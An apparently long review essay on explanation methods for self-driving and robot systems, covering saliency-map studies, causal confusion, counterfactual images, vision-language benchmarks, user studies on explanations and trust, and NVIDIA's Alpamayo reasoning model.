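The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a network called PilotNet to steer by copying a human driver. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) made heat maps from the network's internal activity. Each image-processing layer produces a set of grids, with high values where the layer responds strongly to the picture. The method averages the grids in each layer, enlarges the top layer's average to fit the layer below, and multiplies the two cell by cell. It repeats this layer by layer until the map is the size of the original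 picture, so a spot stays bright only if every layer responded there.

The maps highlighted lane lines and the bases of cars. On a road without painted lanes, they highlighted the cars parked along its edge, and in another picture they highlighted the grass beside the road. They also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, although the team believed that PilotNet's training data contained nothing like it. They did not highlight a crosswalk line that ran across the car's path.

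The team then tested whether these sensible-looking regions controlled the steering. In 200 images, they shifted the highlighted regions sideways and left the rest in place, then did the reverse. Moving the highlighted regions changed the steering nearly as much as moving the whole picture, while moving the background had a much smaller effect. This intervention test is good evidence that PilotNet steered mainly by what lay in those regions.

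The test is weaker evidence for the exact spots on the map, because the team first widened each region by 30 pixels, a margin they chose by trial. They also didn't compare the maps with a cruder way of choosing regions. A program that marks every sharp edge in a picture would also pick out lane lines and cars, and might have passed the same test. NVIDIA hoped the maps would help improve the system, but the paper doesn't describe any fault found with them.

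### Blacking out the highlighted regions

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) describes a steering network whose attention weights scale the input from each of the picture's 200 cells. A cell with a high weight can still have no effect on the steering, because later stages of the network may ignore it.

To find the cells that mattered, their program scatters 500 points over the map, with more where the weights are high. It groups neighbouring points into blobs, outlines each blob, blacks out the pixels inside and runs the network again. The program keeps the blob on the map if the steering prediction gets worse and removes it otherwise.

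On two sets of driving recordings, 62% and 58% of the regions highlighted in the original map were spurious, so anyone who took the map as an explanation would have been wrong about most of them. Some of this is by design, because the attention stage marks anything that might matter, such as bushes where road signs often stand, and the rest of the network makes the final decision.

The method can also remove too much. Suppose a network can steer by either the left or the right lane line. Blacking out either line alone makes no difference because the network can use the other, so the program would remove both from the map, even though the network needs at least one of them. Blacking out blobs in pairs would catch this, but it would take many more runs.

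Adding attention weights did not make the steering noticeably less accurate. On one set of recordings, the average error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, depending on a training setting, compared with 2.54 for a similar network without them. These were open-loop tests, which compare a network's predictions with a human driver's steering and never let the network drive. Kim and Canny's filter made the explanation more accurate without changing the driving.

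*Attentional Bottleneck*, a 2020 paper on an interpretable driving network, shows cases where the heat map misses a cue that a driver should use, such as traffic from the other direction before a right turn. Either the network ignored the cue, or it used the cue and the map failed to show this. Engineers would need to retrain the network in the first case and improve the map in the second.

### A network that brakes because the brake light is on

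Heat maps would be most useful for finding a network that does the right thing for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains how this fault arises when engineers train networks to copy recorded human driving.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes a hypothetical camera that can see both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light and the braking go together in every recording, so a network can learn to predict braking from the light and score well even on recordings it has never seen. When the network drives by itself, no human presses the brake, so the light stays off and the car doesn't slow for a pedestrian. If engineers cover the dashboard and retrain the network, it has to use the pedestrian as its cue, and it drives better than it did with the extra information.

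The dashboard example is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also cite measurements by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't, so it would have scored higher on an open-loop test. But when the two drove for themselves, the network without the path went almost twice as far and averaged 3.4 collisions, compared with 6.5 for the other, although the numbers varied widely between runs.

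The repair that de Haan and colleagues propose works by trial and error:

1. Train one network while randomly hiding some of its inputs and telling it which ones are hidden. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible selections, and the network learns to act on any of them.
2. Let the network act with different selections of inputs, and record its score each time.
3. Use the scores to estimate which inputs help and which hurt, and keep the best selection.

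They tried this on two simple control tasks and three Atari games, adding the previous action to the input as a misleading clue. On the control tasks, a few tens of trial runs were enough to find the right inputs. In two of the games, the repaired player did as well as one that had never received the clue. They did not test the repair on driving, where the trial runs would have to be simulated. The method also needs each input to stand for a separate thing, which pixels do not. For the games, they therefore first had to train another network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers.

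This repair didn't require an explanation, because the scores showed which input was harmful. In the dashboard example, a faithful heat map would have been quicker, because it would have highlighted the light and an engineer could then have covered the dashboard. But some misleading clues are not in the camera image. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, a 2026 paper on robot learning, describes a known problem in which a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. The speed is a separate number, so a heat map of the image cannot show its influence. According to the same paper, each form of the problem has needed its own fix unless an expert keeps correcting the network as it acts, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another.

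### Heat maps that ignore the network

A heat map can expose a fault like the dashboard light only if it depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some popular kinds of heat map barely depend on this. They made heat maps for trained image classifiers, then replaced the networks' weights, the numbers set by training, with random ones. They did this layer by layer, making new maps as they went, until no learned weights were left.

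Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same map however many layers were random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in any picture without a trained network. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. A plain gradient map shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

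A third group of methods fell in between. For a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible in the map after several layers had been randomized, though the map's positive and negative values no longer matched the originals. A person looking at the map could easily have missed the difference.

A small calculation shows why a map that ignores the weights cannot reveal a fault. Suppose a network's braking score is

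score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ is 1 if there is a pedestrian ahead and x₂ is 1 if the dashboard light is on. A sound network has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and a faulty one has w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. In a recording where the driver is already braking for a pedestrian, x₁ and x₂ are both 1, so both networks score 1 and brake. A gradient map consists of the weights themselves, so it points to the pedestrian for the sound network and to the light for the faulty one. A map that depends only on the picture is identical for both. If it happens to highlight the pedestrian, it will make the faulty network look sound.

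In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training pictures. The network could only memorise the shuffled labels, so it did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

A map that passes these tests may still be unfaithful. Kim and Canny's attention weights are learned in training, so they would almost certainly change if the network were randomised, yet most of the regions they marked had no effect on the steering. Adebayo and colleagues tested classifiers rather than driving networks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to networks that locate objects in a scene, which is closer to what a car's perception software does, and found one detector whose maps passed. It also describes a dispute over the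 tests, in which other researchers redesigned them using pictures with several objects and Guided Backpropagation passed the new version. The method's sensitivity to the weights may therefore depend on the pictures, so engineers would be wise to run the test on their own network and road scenes.

### Edited images and a planted fault

A heat map shows where in an image the network responded, but not what it responded to. If the map highlights a traffic light, an engineer still doesn't know whether the colour mattered. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with edited images of street scenes. Most of the team worked at Valeo.ai, the research lab of a car-parts maker.

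OCTET relies on a second network that has learned to compose street scenes from 40 movable elements, many of which correspond to a car or a piece of road. The program first finds the settings of these elements that best reproduce the original photograph. It then adjusts them to make the following cost as small as possible:

cost = D + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + c₄₀).

D measures how far the driving network still is from changing its decision, and each c is how much one element's position, shape or appearance has changed. The number λ sets how heavily the program penalises changes. Because the penalty is based on the sum of the changes, the program tends to alter a few elements and leave the rest alone. In one scene, the network had decided that the car could move left. The edited image showed the parked cars on that side closer, which reversed the decision.

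Reproducing the photograph alters small details, and in about 9% of cases it changes the network's decision before any deliberate edit. The viewer also has to work out which visible differences affected the decision.

To test whether people learn from the edits, Zemni and colleagues trained a network to judge whether a car could turn right, and deliberately gave it a fault that meant cars on the left could also make it answer "can't turn right". They recruited 40 volunteers familiar with this kind of AI and split them randomly into two groups of 20. According to the study's supplementary material, everyone saw 16 pictures with the network's decisions, and one group also saw an edited version of each picture that reversed the decision. Everyone then predicted the network's decisions on 12 new pictures, without edits, and described its behaviour in their own words.

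| | With edited images | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the network's decisions | 70% | 52.5% |
| People who mentioned the left side | 65% | 0% |

The difference in predictions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0028). The researchers chose pictures so that the network was wrong on exactly half. A person who judged every scene correctly and assumed the network would too would have scored 50%, so the group without edits seems to have learned almost nothing about the network.

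The score for finding the fault is somewhat generous, because the researchers counted anyone who used the word "left" as having found it. Most of those answers did identify the fault, though, and one volunteer suggested a cause, asking whether the researchers had mirrored pictures during training without changing the labels. That would have taught the network to treat left and right alike. The paper doesn't confirm this, but an engineer could check it.

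This is better evidence than a convincing picture, but the comparison favoured the edits because each edited image is also another example of the network's behaviour. The group shown edits saw 32 decisions, while the other group saw 16. A fairer control group would have seen 32 ordinary pictures or chosen some test scenes themselves. An assessor who suspected that the left side affected the network's decisions could have uncovered the fault by showing it an empty right lane, with and without a car on the left. The edits can draw attention to the left side even when an assessor doesn't already suspect it.

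OCTET's result may not carry over to other people and tasks. *ACTER* (2024) showed people crashes in a simulated highway task and explained how different earlier actions would have avoided them. The explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures. OCTET altered a picture rather than a sequence of actions, and its volunteers knew the technology, so either difference could explain why the results differed.

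### Asking a model about the scene

Question answering needs the least expertise, so it is attractive to passengers and officials. A 2024 paper on end-to-end driving by Atakishiyev and colleagues includes two small studies meant to show how explanations could support safety assessment. In the first, they asked Video-LLaVA, a general model that answers questions about video, about six driving clips, each 4 to 12 seconds long.

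The model answered three ordinary questions correctly and three harder ones wrongly. When asked why a car was turning left, although it was turning right, the model did not correct the mistake and gave a nonexistent oncoming vehicle as the reason. It also reported a red light in a scene with no traffic light. When asked about a car that drove through a red light, its answer was that the light had turned green. An investigator who believed that answer would have wrongly cleared the car of running the light. The ordinary questions all concerned real roads and the harder ones simulated scenes, so the simulation may have contributed to the errors.

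Video-LLaVA described videos but was not driving any of these cars, so even its correct answers could not show why the driver or the driving software had acted.

The second study takes its data from Cui and colleagues, who trained a simulated car to follow another and used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for each decision among the inputs. The cars' forward speeds and the distance between the cars mattered most. Two other readings, apparently the cars' sideways speeds, had little effect. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest removing them to simplify the system but don't report trying it. An input that hardly matters while one car follows another in a lane could matter a great deal when a car cuts in from the side.

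No safety assessor took part in either study, and neither reports any other participants. The researchers chose the clips, wrote the questions and judged the answers themselves. The studies show that a question-answering model can be fooled, but provide no evidence that its answers help anyone assess a vehicle.

### Answers without a picture

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested on a much larger scale whether such models use the picture at all. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 question-answer pairs. They tested 12 models on it under 17 conditions: clear images, images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog, darkness or a failed camera, and no image.

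The models scored about as well without an image as with a clear one. They used hints in the question and general knowledge of traffic to produce plausible descriptions of streets they had not been shown. They mentioned that an image was damaged only if the question asked about it.

The tests were part of the problem. In a widely used set of driving questions, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's next movement, so a model could score well on them by always giving that answer. Scoring by matching words also favoured answers that merely sounded right. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the questions for their own benchmark. *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, a September 2026 paper on a driving model, still reports that many reference answers in public question sets cannot be worked out from the image alone.

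Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, asked six small, freely available models yes-or-no questions about driving. PaliGemma and SmolVLM both scored 66.7% on the questions about bad weather. PaliGemma did about equally well whether the right answer was yes or no, but SmolVLM was right 86% of the time when the answer was no and only 44% of the time when it was yes. At that rate, if asked whether the driver needed to slow down, SmolVLM would miss more than half of the cases where the driver did.

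Editing clear scenes to add fog, rain or snow changed the models' answers too little. All six still gave confident driving decisions when the picture was blank, and they did little better than chance when a question contained "not". Larger models may do better, but an authority would need to run the same checks before relying on one.

Another benchmark, DriveAnswer, tests models on the same question with and without the evidence needed to answer it. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts even a correct answer as a failure if the model's input did not contain enough evidence to support it. This rule is sensible for answers that might be used as testimony after a crash, where a lucky guess would be worse than "I can't tell".

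These benchmarks test a model's answers rather than its driving, and *Vision and Language* (2026) points out that they seldom measure whether a better description leads to safer braking or yielding. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which plans a car's path and can also answer questions about the scene. Even for that model, a correct answer would not prove that the planned path depended on what the answer mentions.

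### From a picture to a repair

OCTET's volunteers found a fault that Zemni and colleagues had planted, and the researchers themselves came across a possible fault that they had not planted. One of their networks gave the output "don't stop" behind a car whose brake lights seemed to be on. The edited images showed that the output would have changed to "stop" if another vehicle's brake lights had also been on. The researchers called this unexpected and worth investigating, but did not report investigating or repairing it.

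The network that finds charging stations for electric buses, described in the review by Kuznietsov and colleagues, is still the clearest example of a heat map leading to a repair. NVIDIA's maps and Kim and Canny's filtered maps made a network's steering easier to understand but didn't expose anything to fix. The question-answering benchmarks did expose faults, but in the models meant to do the explaining. Researchers found those faults by removing or altering the pictures, since the answers sounded fine.

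Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that researchers have paid far more attention to detecting failures in driving systems than to locating and repairing their causes. They limited their study to modular systems, partly because many existing debugging techniques need access to separate modules. They also cite a study by Parnin and Orso in which tools that point programmers to suspicious lines of ordinary code did not always make repairs quicker, even though programmers can read and change those lines.

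## Experiments that gave people explanations while they looked for faults or drove

OCTET's edited images helped volunteers find a planted fault in a network that judged single images. Some driving faults, however, appear only over several seconds. For example, a car may drive well until it is in a particular lane with another car beside it. To find such a fault, an engineer has to guess what triggers it, then look for cases that would prove the guess wrong.

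### Searching for the event that triggers a fault

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a search tool for looking for faults. The researchers tried it on a simulated four-lane highway, seen from above, where a neural network drives a green car among blue ones. The network learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for good driving. Users search recordings of the green car by choosing from menus how a clip should begin and end, and what should change or stay the same in between.

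Suppose an engineer wants to see how the car gets from the top lane to the bottom one when it starts out behind another car. The engineer picks "Lane 1" and "behind" for the start and "Lane 4" for the end, and specifies that "behind" should change along the way. The tool turns these choices into a formula:

(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane 4.

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "at some point" and G means "from then on". A matching clip therefore starts with the car behind another car in Lane 1, includes a moment when it is no longer behind any car, and finishes in Lane 4. The program reads a recording forwards until a match ends, then backwards to find where the match began.

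The menus allow 30,000 different queries, and people don't need to know any logic to use them. In a usability test with 38 lay people, about 90% answered four of the six questions correctly. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

For the main experiment, the researchers built a driver with a planted fault. It drove normally until the green car was in Lane 2 and above another car on the screen. Then another network, which tried to hit other cars, took over. Thirteen graduate students, who had all taken a course in AI or machine learning, had to work out what triggered the change.

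Eight of the students used ASQ-IT. The other five used HIGHLIGHTS, an older program that scores moments in a recording by importance and shows the highest-scoring ones. It offered 40 clips in a fixed order, and the students could not ask for other clips.

All thirteen students watched two clips of the fault and suggested possible triggers. They then checked their ideas with the tool they had and gave a final answer. The exact trigger scored 3 points, a partly correct answer 1, and an unrelated one 0. In the first round, anyone who listed the exact trigger among several guesses scored 2.

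| | ASQ-IT (8 students) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score after two clips | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Students who found the exact trigger | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

Four of eight students found the trigger with one tool and one of five found it with the other, which is weak evidence that the tools differ. If the same five students would have found the trigger with either tool, random assignment would have put at least four of them in the larger group about 32% of the time.

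The groups differ more in how much their average scores changed, but the scoring made large changes likely. The final round had no 2-point score, so anyone who had earned 2 points in the first round had to score higher or lower. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS students had earned 2 points, compared with one of the eight ASQ-IT students.

The students' methods are more informative than their scores. One ASQ-IT user searched for clips that started in Lane 2 above another car and saw the green car lose control. The student then searched for the same position without specifying a lane, and for Lane 2 on its own, to rule out simpler triggers. The HIGHLIGHTS students could not test their guesses this way. Four of them had the exact trigger among their guesses after two clips, but three gave it up for a vaguer answer. One complained that even 100 videos wouldn't help, "because I need to refute".

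The task suited ASQ-IT, though, because both halves of the trigger were on its menus and a student could search for that exact event. A fault that depended on the car's speed would have been harder to find, because the menus had no option for speed. One of the researchers also sat with every student, encouraging them to think aloud and sometimes clearing up misunderstandings.

ASQ-IT also needs only recordings of what the car did. It doesn't show how the network works inside, and the student has to supply the explanation. If a larger study confirms the result, it will support letting assessors choose which behaviour to examine. Someone who prefers black-box testing could accept that without changing their mind about explanations.

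### Telling people why a robot stopped

In *Explainable AI for System Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020) gave people a written reason for a failure instead of more clips. They simulated Fetch, a one-armed wheeled robot, as it tried to carry objects such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They combined five objects with six causes of failure to get 30 different failures.

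| What the robot could not do | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Move its arm to the object | The object is too far away, or too close to other objects |
| Detect the object | The object is not there, or something is hiding it |
| Navigate to the object | The robot is lost, or its motors are malfunctioning |

Das and colleagues recruited 45 lay people online and split them into three groups. One group got no explanation, one was told only which action failed ("Could not detect the object"), and one was also told the context ("because the desired object is occluded"). Everyone watched twelve failures and said which action had failed and what would fix it. The researchers chart each group's accuracy without giving the percentages, but they report which differences were statistically significant.

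Both kinds of explanation helped people identify the failed action. People who were also given the context chose the right fix significantly more often than people who were told only which action failed. Context would help because, as the table shows, every failed action has two possible causes that need different remedies. Someone who knows only that the robot could not detect the milk can't tell whether to fetch a carton or move something that is blocking the robot's view of it. Uber's first statement after the Tempe crash, that emergency braking was not enabled, was incomplete in the same way.

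The explanations also made people more confident about which action had failed, even when they contained only the failed action. That confidence was reasonable because the explanations identified the action. Only the explanations with context made finding a fix feel easier.

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, repeated the comparison with 70 people and a stronger design. Everyone first diagnosed six failures without help, so the researchers could measure how much each person improved over the next twelve. Some groups also learned the robot's last successful action, such as scanning the table.

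People diagnosed faults better when explanations included context than when they got no explanation (p = 0.0012) or were told only which action had failed. For choosing a fix, the only significant advantage reported for context was over no explanation (p = 0.007), so the study did not fully reproduce the earlier result. The fullest explanations, which gave both context and the last successful step, were especially valuable for failures inside the robot, because a lost robot and one with faulty motors can look the same from outside.

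In both studies the researchers created the failures, so they knew the true causes when they wrote the explanations. An explanation with context therefore included the cause that participants were asked to identify. The results show that lay people can use a correct diagnosis, which matters to someone whose robot has stopped in the kitchen. For an investigator, getting a correct diagnosis is usually harder than using one.

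Das and colleagues trained a network to write the explanations from the robot's internal data. In an office left out of the training data, its explanations were right about 82% of the time, averaged over ten trained versions. The researchers then tested the version that did best there on 41 people, using scenes from the same office. People did about as well with its explanations as with the hand-written ones, although groups of 12 to 15 are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

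The paper does not report how people fared when an explanation was wrong. Some of the network's wrong explanations gave the object's distance as the cause when the real problem was the robot's motor control. A homeowner who believed that would move the cup closer, and the robot still wouldn't come. Fetch gave its explanations only after it had stopped, whereas some newer robots write out plans that a person can correct before the arm moves.

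### Messages to someone who is still driving

A driver has much less time to use an explanation than someone diagnosing a stopped robot. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive through towns and along a highway for about half an hour in a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The car braked by itself when something such as debris or a pedestrian appeared in the road, but the students did the rest of the driving.

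Three groups of students heard a recorded voice about a second before the car braked. One group heard how the car was acting ("Car is braking"), one heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and one heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"). A control group heard nothing.

The messages significantly affected how often the car went over the edge of the road, but not collisions, speeding, missed stop signs, traffic-light violations or driving time. Students who heard only "Car is braking" went over the edge 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Hearing only "Obstacle ahead" made no difference compared with hearing no message.

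Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made students feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive about steering too. This is plausible, but they did not measure it directly. Testing six measures also increases the risk of a chance result. If the measures were independent and the messages had no effect, at least one measure would pass the usual 5% threshold about a quarter of the time. The road-edge result was stronger than that threshold requires, but it needs repeating.

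The students felt best about "Obstacle ahead" alone and worst about the full message, even though the full message produced the safest steering. A company that chose its messages by asking drivers what they liked would therefore have picked a different one than if it had counted their mistakes. All of the messages were true, including the one that went with the worst driving.

People in the car also care about when they hear an explanation. DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing* quotes Lionel Robert, a researcher at the University of Michigan, as saying that explanations promoted trust only if they came before the car acted. All 20 participants in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) preferred to hear the reason before a manoeuvre. These findings are useful to designers of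 passenger screens but less so to crash investigators, who always receive explanations after the crash.

### Passengers who hear wrong explanations

A detailed explanation can reveal that a car has misunderstood its surroundings, even when it drives well. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, studied how passengers react to this. In their experiment, 39 people wearing virtual-reality headsets took three simulated rides of about four minutes each, in varying order.

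On one ride the explanations were deliberately vague. They used "vehicle" for every vehicle, including a bicycle, and "traffic sign" for a traffic light, without mentioning its colour. The explanations on the other two rides were specific. One of these rides had a single mistake in 22 explanations, which was describing a car as a van. The other had 12 mistakes in 24 explanations, such as describing a pedestrian as a cyclist or a green traffic light as "switched off". None of the mistakes affected the driving, and the car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride.

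| Average score | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (7-point scale) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (7-point scale) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (7-point scale) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Times the passenger pressed a button to signal unease or confusion | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride with 12 mistakes than on either of the others. They felt about equally safe with vague explanations and with specific ones that were nearly all correct, although the researchers had predicted that vague ones would be more reassuring. Passengers' wish to take over differed significantly only between the vague ride and the one with 12 mistakes.

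The mistakes were only in the explanations, so the ride with vague explanations would have felt the same if the car had been misidentifying half the objects around it. Vague explanations can keep passengers calm whether or not the car identifies objects accurately, so they give passengers and regulators no evidence about the car's perception.

It is harder to judge whether the extra anxiety was bad. In the simulation it was unnecessary, because the wrong labels had no effect on the driving. In a real car, the software that plans the path may use the same labels, as it did in Uber's test car. If that car had read out its changing labels for Elaine Herzberg, a passenger would have been right to worry.

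Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested wrong explanations on more people. Their 232 participants, many of them students, watched short videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw nine situations three times, with the same driving but a different explanation each time. When the car was braking for a pedestrian, for example, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". One of the wrong versions gave the right action with a wrong reason ("Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road"), and in the other both were wrong ("Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road").

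| | Correct | Right action, wrong reason | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

All of these differences were highly significant. The drop in confidence is the most relevant to assessment, because people rated the same driving as worse when the explanation was wrong. Their confidence fell further if doing what the explanation described would have made the car crash. Afterwards, participants rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important to their decisions than the car's driving ability, though an experiment with so many wrong explanations would draw attention to them.

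The participants may have been acting reasonably, since they did not know whether the explanations came from the driving software. If they came from that software, a pedestrian mistaken for a cyclist would be a warning sign. But if a separate program writes the explanations, as with many after-the-fact methods, its mistakes provide no evidence about the driving. An assessor who didn't know which kind of program had produced an explanation could give a car that drives well a lower rating because of an error in the explanation.

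*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces* found too little evidence to conclude that wrong explanations made more than 60% of people less comfortable. It had only 20 participants, and about 16 would have had to report discomfort to support that conclusion, so the result doesn't contradict the larger study by Kaufman and colleagues.

### When an explanation makes people trust a car too much

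Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study could catch the wrong explanations because they could see the pedestrian on the screen. They could not have caught an explanation that matched the scene but had nothing to do with why the car braked. The researchers wrote even the "accurate" explanations to fit the videos, so "accurate" here means consistent with what a viewer can see. That makes an explanation plausible but not necessarily faithful.

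People are worse at catching errors when they can't check the explanation for themselves. Kaufman and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system anyway. Kaufman and colleagues also cite one study in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI and another in which they increased it. Amitai and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on AI less blindly when they have to explore it for themselves, which is one argument for giving them a search tool instead of a finished summary.

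None of these driving experiments can show whether a good explanation hides bad driving, because the automated driving was always meant to be good. Omeiza and colleagues and Kaufman and colleagues varied the explanations but kept the driving sound. To detect overtrust, researchers would also have to pair bad driving with convincing explanations and check whether people notice the bad driving.

Three of the 27 situations in Kaufman and colleagues' study turned out to contain driving errors: the car broke the speed limit in one, crossed the centre line in another and failed to yield properly in the third. The researchers removed all three from the analysis, which was right for their question, but responses to those videos could have shown whether a correct explanation made viewers more forgiving of a car that was breaking the law.

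Higher trust is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation works. Trust should match how well the car drives. An explanation that raises trust regardless helps the company sell rides but makes an assessor's judgment worse.

### Whether students can stand in for professional assessors

No published controlled experiment appears to have used working regulators, certifiers or crash investigators as participants. Several authors argue that these professionals need explanations but have not tested whether explanations improve their decisions. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), for example, argues that certifiers and accident investigators need to be able to see a robot's ethical reasoning. According to the paper, the proposed "ethical black box" recorder would show an investigator exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible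 Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, argues that explanations could help investigators if their correctness and faithfulness can be guaranteed, but concentrates on passengers.

The closest thing to a test with investigators is one of the RoboTIPS project's staged accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes this accident, which involved a powered frame worn on the upper body. Volunteers acted as both the wearer and the investigators. The exercise tried out a way of investigating but did not compare investigators who had the log with others who didn't.

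Students can probably stand in for experts on tasks that depend on ordinary reasoning. Students in the ASQ-IT study who wanted to disprove a guess needed to choose their own clips, and a certifier trying to do the same would too. An explanation that fits two different causes is as ambiguous to an expert as to a lay person, unless the expert has other evidence.

Professionals usually have other evidence, so explanations are unlikely to help them by the same amount. In the 2021 study, Das and colleagues removed ten of their 80 recruits because those ten had diagnosed every failure correctly before seeing any explanation. Experienced investigators may often be able to diagnose simple failures without one too, and an explanation might help them only with the hard ones. They also have more time. The ASQ-IT students spent about 45 minutes on their task, while the NTSB spent twenty months on the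 Tempe crash and could check parts of Uber's account against other evidence.

Expertise could also make people trust a car more. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about self-driving cars were more comfortable relying on the car and more confident in its driving. This may only mean that enthusiasts read more about the subject, and self-rated knowledge is not the same as professional experience in certifying cars. But the result is a reason not to assume that experts are more sceptical.

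The experiments differ from regulatory practice most in the source of the explanations, which were written or generated by researchers with no stake in getting a car approved. When the researchers included mistakes on purpose, these were usually visible in the scene, whereas Cruise misled regulators mainly by leaving something out. An experiment could imitate this by giving some students a selective account from a fictional manufacturer, but none of these studies did.

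A practical way to include professionals would be to ask working investigators to examine the same staged accident. Some would get only the witnesses and the video, others would also get the machine's log, and a third group would get the maker's explanation as well as the log. Because the researchers would have staged the accident, they would know its cause and could count how many investigators found it. The maker's explanation should sometimes be wrong, to test whether investigators with the log notice.

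## Whether reasoning in words makes NVIDIA's Alpamayo drive better

In the experiments with drivers and passengers, the explanations did not affect how the car drove. Some newer driving models write a reason first, then use that text as one input when choosing a path. NVIDIA (2026) promotes its family of such models, Alpamayo, as a way to build vehicles with "humanlike judgment" that handle rare situations more safely. If that is right, an explanation can improve how a vehicle drives even if no engineer or regulator reads it.

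### From camera images to a path

NVIDIA's paper on the first version, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), describes a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and text and outputs text and movements. The model receives two seconds of video from two forward cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, along with a record of the car's motion. It can also receive a route instruction, such as "turn left".

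The model first generates a short causal explanation, such as "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers" in one scene with roadworks. A second, smaller network then produces the path. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in a few steps to form a plan for the next six seconds, with an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second. This second network can use everything the first one computed from the images, the car's motion and the text. The text can therefore influence the path, but the design doesn't guarantee that it does.

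The model takes 99 milliseconds to run, including 70 to write about 40 tokens (words or parts of words). A version that writes nothing takes 29 milliseconds. At 30 mph, a car travels about a metre in the extra 70 milliseconds.

### 700,000 labelled clips and three rewards

NVIDIA had 80,000 hours of recorded human driving from 25 countries. To teach the model to reason, NVIDIA added causal explanations to 700,000 short clips. The labeller starts from a moment about half a second before the driver changed what the car was doing. The labeller lists anything visible in the previous two seconds that could have influenced the driver, then watches the next six seconds to see what the driver did. The labeller picks that decision from a fixed list, which includes yielding and changing lanes, and writes a sentence linking it to its causes. Listing the possible causes first keeps the labeller from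 citing something that had not happened yet. AI models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the labels, and people wrote or checked roughly a tenth.

Nobody asked the drivers for their reasons, so the labels are themselves after-the-fact explanations. If a driver slowed down on hearing a siren, the label would name something the cameras showed instead. The model learns to write the reasons a sensible observer would give, which may differ from the driver's own.

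NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning. The model produced several answers for each scene, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Three rewards made up the score:

- **Quality of reasoning.** Another AI model gave the text 0 to 5 points for how well it agreed with the label.
- **Match between reasoning and path.** A program converted the path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and compared them with the action in the text. The model got 1 point if both speed and steering agreed, and otherwise 0.
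- **Quality of path.** The model scored higher for staying close to the human driver's path and lost points for collisions and jerky movement.

NVIDIA added the rewards one at a time.

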